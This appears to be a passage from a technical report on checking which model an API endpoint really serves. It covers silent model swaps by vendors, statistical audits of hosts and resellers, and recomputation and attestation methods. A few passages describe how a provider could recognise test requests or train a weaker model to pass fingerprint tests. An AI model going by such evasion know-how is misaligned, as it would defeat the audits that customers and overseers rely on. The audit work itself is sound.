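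In August, DeepSeek replaced the preview version of "deepseek-v4-pro" with a new release and told customers to keep using the same name. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Pro API Update Adds Responses API Support* (2026) reported that the documentation identified the current version as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. The AI Downside later complained that "deepseek-v4-pro" was supposed to mean one thing.

DeepSeek has always reused the same names for successive releases. Between May 2024 and April 2026, "deepseek-chat" referred to 11 successive releases, two of them introduced a week apart. In October 2026 the company began serving a new version of V4.1 Flash as "deepseek-flash". The new version scored 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 31.2, and gave shorter replies. Most customers probably welcome such an improvement, but anyone comparing results from before and after the change would be comparing two models.

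A dated name normally stays with one release. The date in "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", the entry in the Codex user's log, specifies which version of GPT-5.2 is meant. When a publisher retires a dated version, customers expect requests for it to return an error rather than a reply from its successor. The address of DeepSeek's temporary endpoint for V3.2-Speciale included the endpoint's end date, in the suffix "expires_on_20251215".

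With an open-weight model, a customer can keep using a version after the publisher replaces it. NVIDIA (2026) began offering the August release of V4 Pro under its dated name 11 days after DeepSeek published the weights. If DeepSeek had gone ahead with its plan, customers could have switched to NVIDIA's endpoint or run the weights themselves, but they would still have had to check the precision, chat template and other settings.

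### Notice, choice, price and reason

The table compares OpenAI's rerouting in Codex, both versions of Anthropic's safeguard for AI development, and DeepSeek's abandoned plan.

| | OpenAI, February | Anthropic, 9 June | Anthropic, from 11 June | DeepSeek, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would answer | GPT-5.2 | A weakened Fable 5 | In apps, an Opus model; in the API, nothing unless the developer opts in | V4.1 Flash |
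| Notice | General policy; model name in a log | General policy only | Each time | Email and change log, four days ahead |
| Choice | Apply for trusted access | None | API customers choose whether to use a fallback | None at DeepSeek; other hosts had the weights |
| Price | Flat subscription | Presumably Fable 5's | The rate of each model that ran, and some refusals | Flash's lower price |
| Reason | Cyberattacks | Faster AI development elsewhere | The same | A cheaper model that DeepSeek considered better |

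OpenAI and Anthropic had more serious reasons than DeepSeek for switching models. Those reasons justify withholding the stronger model, but not hiding that another one answered. Both companies could refuse a risky request outright, as they do by default in their APIs. A fallback helps people who would rather have a weaker answer than none, but they can judge that answer properly only if they know which model produced it.

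A company can also offer less choice when it switches models for safety reasons. Classifiers that anyone could switch off would protect nobody, so OpenAI compromised by checking who was asking. DeepSeek had no such constraint and could leave V4 Pro running, which it did once customers objected. Its motive for switching to V4.1 Flash was partly cost, since according to the release note, that model lets DeepSeek serve more users for less money.

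### Whether a name can stand for a routing rule

Each company could argue that its model name stands for a rule about what answers a request, and not for one set of weights. "deepseek-flash" already works this way, because it means the newest Flash model. Fable 5 with a fallback is a more complicated case. For a prompt x, let r(x) be the probability that a classifier flags it, and let F and O be the output distributions of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. If flagging depends only on the prompt, the customer gets reply y with probability

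S(y | x) = (1 − r(x)) · F(y | x) + r(x) · O(y | x)

The total variation distance between this mixture and Fable 5 alone is r(x) times the distance between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It ranges from zero for prompts the classifiers never flag to the full distance between the two models for prompts they always flag.

This difference barely shows in an average over all traffic. If Anthropic's first safeguard had completely changed 0.03 per cent of replies, the average distance would have been 0.0003, and an auditor would have needed about 10,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected reply. Meanwhile, developers of language models could have received weakened answers all day. A standard for routed services therefore has to consider the affected topics separately.

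A model name can reasonably refer to a routing rule if customers can read the rule in advance and see which model answered each request. Anthropic's first safeguard did not meet the second condition, because users could not tell when it applied, although the policy was public in a 319-page document. OpenAI came closer in February because its log showed the right model name, but users had to switch the log on, so it was a poor substitute for notifying them.

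Anthropic's current API meets the second condition but only part of the first. It publishes the categories, but not the default fallback for each model and category or the exact criteria, which would help people evade the classifiers. Customers can't always predict which model will answer, so the label on each reply matters more. Evaluators already rely on that label. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, stores the name of the model that produced each answer. Without that record, a published score for "Fable 5" could combine answers from two models in unknown proportions.

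OpenAI's rule depended on the customer as well as the prompt. Someone with trusted access might get GPT-5.3-Codex for a request that would go to GPT-5.2 for another user. Two testers could therefore have reached different conclusions about which model the name referred to, and each could have been right about their own account.

### What a check of the weights would miss

An inspector who could verify the weights on each OpenAI server would have found genuine copies of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 on their respective servers. The substitution happened before a request reached either model, so the inspector would need evidence about individual replies to detect it.

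The same is true of Fable 5's visible fallback. Even evidence about individual replies wouldn't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because their weights are identical. Customers pay for, or have to qualify for, a difference in the classifiers.

Anthropic's hidden safeguard could have passed a stricter inspection that checked Fable 5's weights file. With a modified prompt or a steering vector, the original weights would have produced every weakened answer. With parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the original file would also have been intact, and an inspector would have noticed the change only by checking everything else the server had loaded, including the small added matrices.

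A weight check would have worked best on DeepSeek's plan, because V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash have different, publicly available weights. The inspector would still need to know which release the customer had been promised, since the preview was the correct model to serve under "deepseek-v4-pro" only until 13 August.

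## Outside tests of DeepSeek hosts and API resellers

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested companies that host DeepSeek's open-weight models and resellers of closed models from OpenAI and Google, comparing their endpoints with the publishers' own. They found many differences but much less evidence of what caused them.

### Seven routes to DeepSeek-V4-Flash

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues requested DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 from seven providers: DeepSeek's own API, the Chinese cloud services Aliyun, Volcengine Ark and Baidu Qianfan, and StreamLake, DeepInfra and DigitalOcean through the marketplace OpenRouter. Their program, Ventor-QTest, uses one measurement to detect a steady difference from DeepSeek's API and another to detect occasional large differences.

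To measure the steady difference, they wrote 12 prompts that ask the model to pick a digit at random, sometimes with stated odds. Each prompt allows two to four digits, and any other reply counts as "other". DeepSeek's API returns the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, so one request per prompt gives the reference probabilities. For other endpoints, which may not return probabilities, they sent each prompt 50 times at temperature 1 and counted the digits that came back.

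The score for a prompt is the KL divergence between these frequencies and the reference. Suppose the reference gives two digits an equal chance and an endpoint returns the first one 35 times out of 50:

0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.50) = 0.082 nats

Some of this is due to chance. Fifty fair coin tosses seldom split 25 to 25, so even a perfect copy would average about 0.01. Wu and colleagues estimated this bias for each prompt from 20,000 simulated samples, subtracted it, and averaged the results over the 12 prompts.

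The second measurement uses longer replies. In each of 20 runs, all seven routes received the same new prompt and each wrote a 500-token sequence. DeepSeek's API, the reference, then gave the probability p of each token, and the token's surprise is −ln p. From this, Wu and colleagues subtracted the average surprise of the reference's own choices at that position. For example, if the reference gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the average surprise is 0.80 nats, and the tokens score −0.45, 0.81 and 1.50. An endpoint that draws tokens with the same probabilities averages zero, while one that uses 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12 averages 0.14. A run's score is the absolute value of the average over all 500 tokens.

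This second score can miss a difference. In the example, an endpoint with probabilities of 0.645, 0.355 and 0 would also score zero on average, although it would never generate the third token.

| Route | Steady difference (nats) | 95% interval | Long replies: median | Long replies: 95th percentile | Terminal-Bench tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.001 | −0.014 to 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 53.9 |
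| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.078 to 0.161 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 51.7 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.079 to 0.177 | 0.009 | 0.054 | 37.1 |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.159 | 0.113 to 0.207 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 59.6 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.146 to 0.237 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 42.7 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.236 to 0.353 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 58.4 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.471 to 0.677 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 50.6 |

DeepSeek's API matched its own stated probabilities, and the test rejected all six other routes. Each of those six had a p-value of 0.00035, the lowest that 20,000 simulations can give after correcting for seven tests. If two digits should be equally likely, a score of 0.12 corresponds to a split of about 74 to 26, and 0.57 to about 97 to 3. The difference at DigitalOcean persisted in four later batches, which scored between 0.121 and 0.148.

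Only StreamLake and DigitalOcean stood out on the long replies. With 20 runs, the 95th percentile is almost exactly the second-highest score, so it gives little information about how often large deviations happen.

### Why a rejection doesn't identify the cause

The steady difference shows that an endpoint chose digits differently from DeepSeek's on 12 prompts during one period. Wu and colleagues stress that one can't tell from text alone which part of the claim had changed, or whether anyone meant to change it. The possible causes are the same as in the audit of Llama endpoints.

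A difference in sampling settings alone could produce a score close to DeepInfra's average. If the reference gives three digits probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, a provider with the same weights and a top-p of 0.85 will score about 0.105 nats on that prompt. Wu and colleagues requested the same temperature from every provider, but their records don't include top-p.

Precision doesn't explain the ranking either. DeepInfra, the only provider to declare one (FP8), had the smallest difference of the six.

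When all six outside hosts differ from the reference, the reference may be the unusual one. Moonshot's API for Kimi K2 used unreleased components, and DeepSeek's API might too. The scores vary too much for all six hosts to have been running the same thing, but they don't show how much the hosts differed from one another. A separate installation of the public weights, like those Artificial Analysis uses, would have shown whether DeepSeek's own API matched the release.

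### Whether the differences affected users' work

Prompts about random digits are a sensitive test because no answer is correct, so the model's choice can shift easily. The same shift may matter little when a question has a right answer. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the seven routes scored between 69.7 and 74.7 per cent, a gap of ten questions. Wu and colleagues found little sign that either measure predicted these scores. Routes with larger typical deviations on long replies scored slightly higher, probably by chance.

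They then ran Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line. The steady difference didn't predict success here either (correlation 0.08). Aliyun, which differed most from DeepSeek, solved 45 tasks to DeepSeek's 48, while Ark and StreamLake solved more than DeepSeek.

DigitalOcean solved only 33. Wu and colleagues sorted the tasks by how many requests the agent typically needed on five of the other routes, which they call exposure, and divided them into quarters:

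| Requests per task | DigitalOcean (% solved) | Five other routes (% solved) | DigitalOcean timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 82.6 | 76.5 | 4 of 23 tasks |
| Second quarter | 31.8 | 62.7 | 10 of 22 |
| Third quarter | 18.2 | 37.3 | 16 of 22 |
| Most | 13.6 | 28.2 | 17 of 22 |

They suggest that a long task gives a rare, large deviation more chances to ruin the result. The fall from 82.6 to 13.6 per cent is weaker support for this than it looks, because tasks with more requests were harder on every route. DigitalOcean's shortfall was also largest in the second quarter and shrank after that, but under this explanation it should have grown.

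Slow service is at least as likely a cause. Of DigitalOcean's 56 failures, 47 were timeouts, and it solved 33 of the 42 tasks that didn't time out. That rate overstates its performance because hard tasks are the most likely to time out, but a badly damaged model would probably have solved fewer. StreamLake also weakens the theory, because it had nearly the same extreme scores on long replies and still solved 58.4 per cent of the tasks. Wu and colleagues accept that slow service could explain the result. They call the link exploratory and note that they ran the benchmark and the long-reply test at different times.

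### Resellers of closed models

Anyone can host DeepSeek's weights, but GPT-5 and Gemini are available only through their publishers and licensed partners. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and official prices are high for many students and researchers. Resellers serve these users by forwarding requests, or claiming to, through their own accounts.

*Real Money, Fake Models*, a study from the CISPA research centre in Germany, calls such a service a "shadow API" if it sells indirect access to closed models in restricted regions, uses its own credentials and doesn't document where it sends requests. The definition excludes cloud partners such as Azure and marketplaces that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter.

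The researchers began with code published with papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language model API, 21 used a shadow API. They searched GitHub for those APIs' addresses and eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that had relied on them, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals who gave no verifiable identity. Four had closed before the study ended.

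Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H. Each offered the same eight models, so there were 24 endpoints. The researchers used LLMmap to identify the model behind each one. This program sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. The table shows LLMmap's best matches.

| Model sold | Service A | Service E | Service H |
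|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as sold | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as sold |
| GPT-5-mini | as sold | as sold | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | as sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | as sold | as sold | as sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | as sold | as sold | as sold |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as sold | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as sold | DeepSeek-Chat |

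Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but at an unusually large distance. To check their methods, the researchers set up six endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases, which would mean about one false mismatch among 24 honest endpoints, and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. The MMD test that Gao and colleagues had used on Llama missed 19 per cent of substitutions.

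Some of the 11 mismatches do not look like attempts to save money. In four of them, the best match was a larger or newer model from the same family. Service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its replies looked like those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The endpoint that matched DeepSeek-V3-0324 may only have been out of date, because that model is an earlier release of the one DeepSeek sold as "deepseek-chat".

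Even when LLMmap correctly flags an endpoint, it can name the wrong substitute, because it can only choose from the models in its database. It matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, solved 3.3 per cent of those problems when the researchers ran it themselves. GLM-4-9B is therefore very unlikely to have written the resellers' answers. They more plausibly came from another strong model, or from GPT-5 with added instructions.

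The match is more convincing for service H's GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-7B scored within two points of the official GPT-4o-mini on GPQA but 11 points below it on AIME, so a buyer who ran only GPQA could have missed the switch.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check everywhere but had the largest losses of accuracy. It answered 83.8 per cent of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly through Google's API and about 37 per cent through each reseller, a gap of up to 47.21 points. On a legal reasoning task the gap was 40 to 43 points. The study's conjecture, which it does not test, is that the resellers had switched off the model's thinking or cut it sharply. The losses were so similar that a shared supplier or a fault in shared software would explain them more easily than three separate decisions to cheat. Most of the 17 services ran on the same open-source program for reselling access,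 or on a version derived from it.

Results varied considerably between services and models. On science and mathematics, service E averaged 2.6 points below the official APIs, while service A averaged 9.8 points below. Service A's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points on AIME even though it matched the advertised model. Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict accuracy.

Resellers can also distort safety research. When harmful requests were disguised by one known method, responses from the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while those from the resellers scored about 0.67. A researcher using the resellers would therefore have reported that the model was safer than it was.

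The study uses "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint sold under one model's name whose replies match another model. It adds that a mismatch doesn't establish intent. The reseller may have bought access from someone who switched the model. The findings apply only to the three services tested, which may have changed suppliers since.

### Ordinary prompts and a local copy

Other tests trade off the number of requests against the resources the tester needs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary requests from real chat logs. For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one reply from the endpoint and generates 100 with a trusted local copy of the model. The tester then uses the local copy to score all 101 replies by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens each reply's tokens fall.

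If the endpoint serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to take any place in this ranking, so about ten of the 100 replies should fall in each tenth of the range. A model that picks less likely tokens will have too many replies at one end. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how unevenly the replies are spread.

Zhu and colleagues replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of an endpoint's replies with those of a quantized copy and averaged the detection rate over this range. For 4-bit copies of three small models, their test averaged 39 to 64 per cent and the MMD test 21 to 63 per cent. For 8-bit copies, their test averaged 5 to 13 per cent, not far above the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

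The rank test is less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. One provider left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. The MMD test flagged this endpoint every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, it flagged the endpoint 21 per cent of the time, close to the rank test's 19 per cent. The rank test needs 10,000 local replies per audit, which only the publisher can produce for a closed model.

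### Replacing only some of the requests

A provider can also switch models on only a fraction of requests, which is harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the MMD test did no better than chance at detecting the substitution in large Llama models when an 8-bit copy generated 20 per cent of the replies.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, designed their test, IRIS, for this situation. It asks for random digits or short random strings and trains a classifier on 179 features of the replies, such as how often each symbol follows another. A reply that would be unusual for the promised model is a "tell". If the substitute answers a fraction ε of requests and produces a tell with probability q, and the real model almost never does, the number of requests needed is

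m = ln(1/δ)/(ε · q)

where δ is the accepted chance of missing the substitution. With one request in ten replaced, tells in half the substitute's replies and a 5 per cent chance of a miss, m is 60. Halving the fraction doubles the number. If the real model produces tells almost as often as the substitute, halving the fraction quadruples it.

IRIS runs a small pilot on known models to estimate these rates before it queries the suspect endpoint. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 17 models from OpenRouter by mixing real replies from one model into those of another. With 80 requests and 30 per cent of replies replaced, it detected the mixture 85 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of unmixed samples. When the substitute was in its library, it also estimated the replaced fraction to within about 0.04. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 possible pairs, which were ruled out in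 the pilot as too hard, mostly because the two models were closely related.

IRIS also told apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same open-weight model. The IRIS paper attributes this to real differences in quantization and kernels. The test is impressively sensitive, but a customer couldn't use such a result to accuse a provider of wrongdoing, since nearly any two providers would test as different.

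### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tests models using single-word replies. Its prompts ask for a random number, colour, animal or city, or for a coin flip, with ten such tasks in each of four languages. Models tend strongly towards particular answers. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

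Bruckner collected 326,047 replies from 165 models on OpenRouter for $34.44, and measured the distance between models by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1. The median distance was 0.14 between two samples of the same model and 0.46 between two different models. With all 40 combinations of task and language, and a threshold chosen to make the two error rates equal, the test wrongly rejects 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepts the same share of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, both error rates are 10.6 per cent.

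Errors rise when the reference comes from another provider. Copies of the same model at two providers had a median distance of 0.23, and 10 of 34 pairs were farther apart than the closest 5 per cent of different models. That threshold is low, since most different models are much farther apart. The largest distance was 0.72, between the Cloudflare and Parasail versions of Llama-3.2-3B, which is well beyond the typical distance between unrelated models. Bruckner lists updated weights, approved quantization and caching as innocent explanations for such gaps.

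### Following one endpoint over time

All these tests need a trusted reference. Change tracking instead compares an endpoint with its own past behavior, which suits closed models. Wu and colleagues describe two such methods by Chauvin and colleagues. Log Probability Tracking requests a single token and tracks its log probability, so it works only where the endpoint returns log probabilities. B3IT needs only the returned text. It uses "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied at low temperature, so a slight change in the model can change which token the endpoint returns.

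A method that reacts to such small changes will also react to many harmless ones, like a software update. A customer also can't use it to check whether the endpoint was serving the right model on the first day.

### Query budgets

The table gives typical budgets for one audit. Wu and colleagues warn that tests run on such budgets aren't equally accurate, because they detect different things.

| Test | Requests to the endpoint | What the tester needs | Main use |
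|---|---|---|---|
| Ventor-QTest, steady difference | 600, one token each | 12 requests to a reference that returns probabilities | Size of a lasting difference |
| Ventor-QTest, long replies | 20, of 500 tokens each | 10,000 scoring requests to that reference | Occasional large deviations |
| MMD test | 200 to 250 per test, ten tests for a verdict | An equal sample from a reference | Any difference in replies |
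| Rank test | 100, up to 30 tokens each | 10,000 replies from a local copy | Substitution, and some 4-bit copies |
| IRIS | 80, for 30% replacement | Samples from the real model and likely substitutes | Partial substitution |
| One-word answers | 120 to 600, one token each | A stored sample from a trusted endpoint | Identity of the model |
| LLMmap | 3 to 8 | About 1,200 requests per known model, in advance | Best match among known models |

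These tests are rarely expensive. At DeepSeek's prices, the 600 one-token requests cost about a third of a cent. Miao used 250 requests and a stored reference to compare 16 models with one another, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. A small business could run a test like that every day if it had a reference it trusted.

### Requests that a provider can recognise

These tests sample only the requests the tester sends. A provider that can tell those requests from ordinary traffic can answer them with the promised model and use a cheaper one for everything else. Cai and colleagues treat this as a basic weakness of tests with known prompts, including benchmarks and the question "What model are you?". A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a failure, since a provider has little reason to fail on purpose.

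A provider could more easily notice a test that sends hundreds of requests for random digits than the rank test, which sends each everyday prompt once. However, Zhu and colleagues have not tried the rank test against a provider that knows the method. Wu and colleagues point out that new prompts prevent a provider from preparing exact answers but not from recognising the type of request. Bruckner argues that imitating a model's answers to arbitrary everyday questions would amount to running the model. That may be true if the supply of questions is unlimited, but Zhang and colleagues cite work in which a weaker model learned to pass fingerprint tests.

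Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities stronger evidence than text because small changes in the weights affect them. But a provider can stop returning them, or return genuine ones only for requests it thinks are tests.

An honest provider can cause the same problem unintentionally. During Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025, a tester's requests could all have gone to unaffected servers. Similarly, a thousand requests for random digits would never reveal Claude Fable 5's fallback to an Opus model.

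## Recomputation and attestation as proof of what was served

A cooperating provider can supply evidence about the replies it sells, so the customer no longer has to rely on test requests that the provider might recognise. With recomputation, the provider keeps a small record of each reply, and a verifier with the same weights reruns a sample of the replies. With attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software on the server.

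### TOPLOC's record of the largest activations

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) developed the recomputation method *TOPLOC* at the company Prime Intellect. It uses the activations from a model's last layer, which are 4,096 numbers per token in Llama-3.1-8B. Storing them all would take 262 KB for every 32 tokens. TOPLOC records only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens, in 258 bytes.

Rounding affects large activations least. Ong and colleagues ran 2,000 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and recomputed the activations at the 2,048th token. The exponent, the power of two that sets a number's size, matched for 99.5 per cent of the 128 largest values but 91.5 per cent of all values.

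To save space, the provider stores a polynomial that passes through the 128 points, each pairing a position in the list with its value. The verifier runs the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, then finds the 128 largest activations and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. The polynomial returns the provider's value at any position the provider also recorded and an arbitrary number at any other.

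The verifier compares the exponents first, then the mantissas, which hold the remaining digits. In BF16, 6.5 and 6.53125 have the same exponent, and their mantissas are one step apart. The reply passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and, where the exponents match, the mantissas differ by a mean of at most 10 steps and a median of at most 8.

Ong and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma-2-9B, using A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs and three attention kernels. Honest runs never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The method also detected BF16 computation when the provider had promised FP32. There were no false positives or false negatives.

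Ong and colleagues did not test the changes a provider is most likely to make, such as 4-bit weights or a compressed KV cache. In preliminary tests, FP8 was hard to distinguish from BF16. They expect that detecting FP8 may require the verifier to use the same hardware and attention software as the provider.

TOPLOC also can't show that the promised model generated the reply. A provider could generate it with a small model, then run the promised large model over the finished text to produce a valid record. That costs much less than generating the reply with the large model.

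### Predicting each token with DiFR

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, closed this gap by checking the choice of tokens. Servers such as vLLM pick a token at random by adding noise to every score and taking the largest total:

total(i) = z(i) + T · g(i)

Here z(i) is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature, and g(i) is noise generated from a random seed. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and predict the token.

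Suppose tokens A, B and C have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, noise of 0.1, 0.5 and −0.3, and a temperature of 1. Their totals are 2.1, 2.0 and −0.1, so the verifier expects A, which has the highest. If the provider returned B, the margin is 0.1, which rounding could explain, but if it returned C, the margin is 2.2, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. The method, Token-DiFR, caps extreme margins, then averages them all over many tokens, and it needs no record beyond the text and the seed.

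Karvonen and colleagues generated replies to 2,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on A100 and H200 GPUs. Honest installations matched the verifier's choice on at least 95 per cent of tokens. The 4-bit versions matched on 92 or 93 per cent, so the verifier needs many tokens to distinguish them from honest installations.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The scores measure how well the test separates faulty from honest batches when it may wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of honest ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

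| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The temperature change went undetected because the honest runs came from different types of GPU and already varied by more than the change caused. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

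Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a sampling fault that, for 1 per cent of tokens, picked at random between the two most probable. The average margin revealed this fault in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A version of the test that used only the largest margins also detected it in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 10,000 tokens. A publisher could run such a test on its own traffic to look for faults like the one that made Claude drop its most probable token.

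A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, and needs far fewer tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from four tokens and an 8-bit cache from 16. Detecting an 8-bit cache almost perfectly in Llama-3.1-8B took about 0.3 bytes per token, compared with 0.6 for TOPLOC. Karvonen and colleagues also detected 4-bit weights from TOPLOC's records by training a classifier on them, so TOPLOC's weakness with quantization comes partly from its fixed thresholds. Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR can't show which model generated the text.

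Token-DiFR needs the provider's cooperation at ordinary temperatures, because the verifier must know the seed and the sampling code. With speculative decoding, the provider would also have to record how it chose each token. At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so anyone with the weights can check an endpoint. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five hosts of Llama-3.1-8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's replies were close to the BF16 reference. SiliconFlow advertised FP8, and its replies were about as far from the reference as those of a local FP8 copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were farther away. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by serving the real model only at temperature zero.

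### The threshold as a definition

How much deviation a verifier accepts determines which installations count as the same model. The next table shows this for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with one H200 running vLLM in BF16 as the reference. The first five rows use the original weights in BF16. The middle column gives the margin that 99 per cent of tokens stayed within. The last column gives the share of tokens that the verifier's own sampling limits would have ruled out, and the middle column excludes these tokens.

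| Installation | 99th percentile of margin | Tokens ruled out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One H200, vLLM | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Four H200s, vLLM | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Four A100s, vLLM | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| One A100, vLLM | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| One H200, Hugging Face software | 2.26 | 0.24 |
| FP8 weights | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| FP8 KV cache | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 4-bit weights | 1.35 | 1.14 |

If a contract sets a limit on the 99th percentile, no limit accepts every installation of the original weights and rejects every quantized version. A limit of 0.2 rejects every quantized version but also an honest provider with one A100. Raising it to 0.7 accepts that provider, along with FP8 weights and an FP8 cache. A limit of 2.3 accepts every honest installation, but also the 4-bit version.

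The share of ruled-out tokens works better here. A limit of 0.25 per cent would pass all five honest installations and fail all three quantized ones. But only 0.03 percentage points separate the Hugging Face installation from the FP8 weights, so another honest installation could easily fail. The definition of "the same model" therefore also depends on which measure is chosen.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main set of honest installations because those runs deviated about as much as an FP8 cache did. By that standard, a provider could load the right weights in the right precision and still fail. Karvonen and colleagues let the user decide whether such differences are acceptable. They also suggest a simpler way to set the limit, by choosing a small change the user would tolerate, such as an FP8 cache, and flagging anything that deviates more. A customer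 can understand this kind of limit more easily than a limit on margins.

A verifier could also narrow the range of honest variation by matching the provider's set-up. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 113 prompts at temperature zero are enough to identify the serving software, the attention software and the type of GPU. The method works only for set-ups the tester has already studied.

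### Recomputation methods from 2026

Newer methods are designed to reduce what the verifier needs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all intermediate values of a calculation and later reveals only a small part for checking. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B. The method assumes that different models produce distinguishable values, so it also depends on how much variation the verifier allows from an honest provider.

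For closed models, *IMMACULATE* has the provider prove how much the scores that produced a reply differ from the claimed model's scores. It checks a small share of requests and looks for a pattern across them rather than an exact match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines recomputation with attestation. The provider records the values that pass between blocks of layers, and the customer reruns selected blocks inside protected hardware.

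### What Tinfoil's servers attest

Tinfoil sells access to open-weight models on servers that customers can check before they send a prompt. Each model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's operator can't read or alter it. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the firmware, the operating system's core and the configuration, and signs a report containing the hashes.

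The weights need a separate check because the machine loads them after the processor has made these measurements. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes one such check. Tinfoil divides the model files into 4 KB blocks, hashes each block, and combines the hashes until a single root hash remains. The operating system checks every block against the root hash as it reads the files, and returns an error if any bit is wrong. The root hash is in the configuration file, so the processor's signed report covers the weights indirectly.

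Tinfoil's *Model weights* includes an example of this configuration file, or manifest, for Google's Gemma 4 31B:

| Entry | Value in the example | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine version | A version of Tinfoil's system image | Operating system |
| Repository | google/gemma-4-31B-it at revision 419b2efe | Published source of the model files |
| Model package | Root hash beginning 0900ca6b | Every byte of those files |
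| Container image | A vLLM image identified by its SHA-256 hash | Serving software |
| Launch command | File path, the name "gemma-4-31b-it", port 8001 | Options set at launch |
| Hardware | 16 processor cores, 64 GB of memory, one GPU | Size of the machine |

According to Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture*, the customer's software checks that the signature on the report leads back to AMD, the processor's maker, and compares the hashes with those in a public log that Tinfoil can't rewrite. It also checks that the encrypted connection ends inside the attested machine. The machine checks NVIDIA's attestation of each GPU and won't start if the check fails. For a public model, anyone can download the same revision, rebuild the package and compare root hashes.

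### What the manifest leaves open

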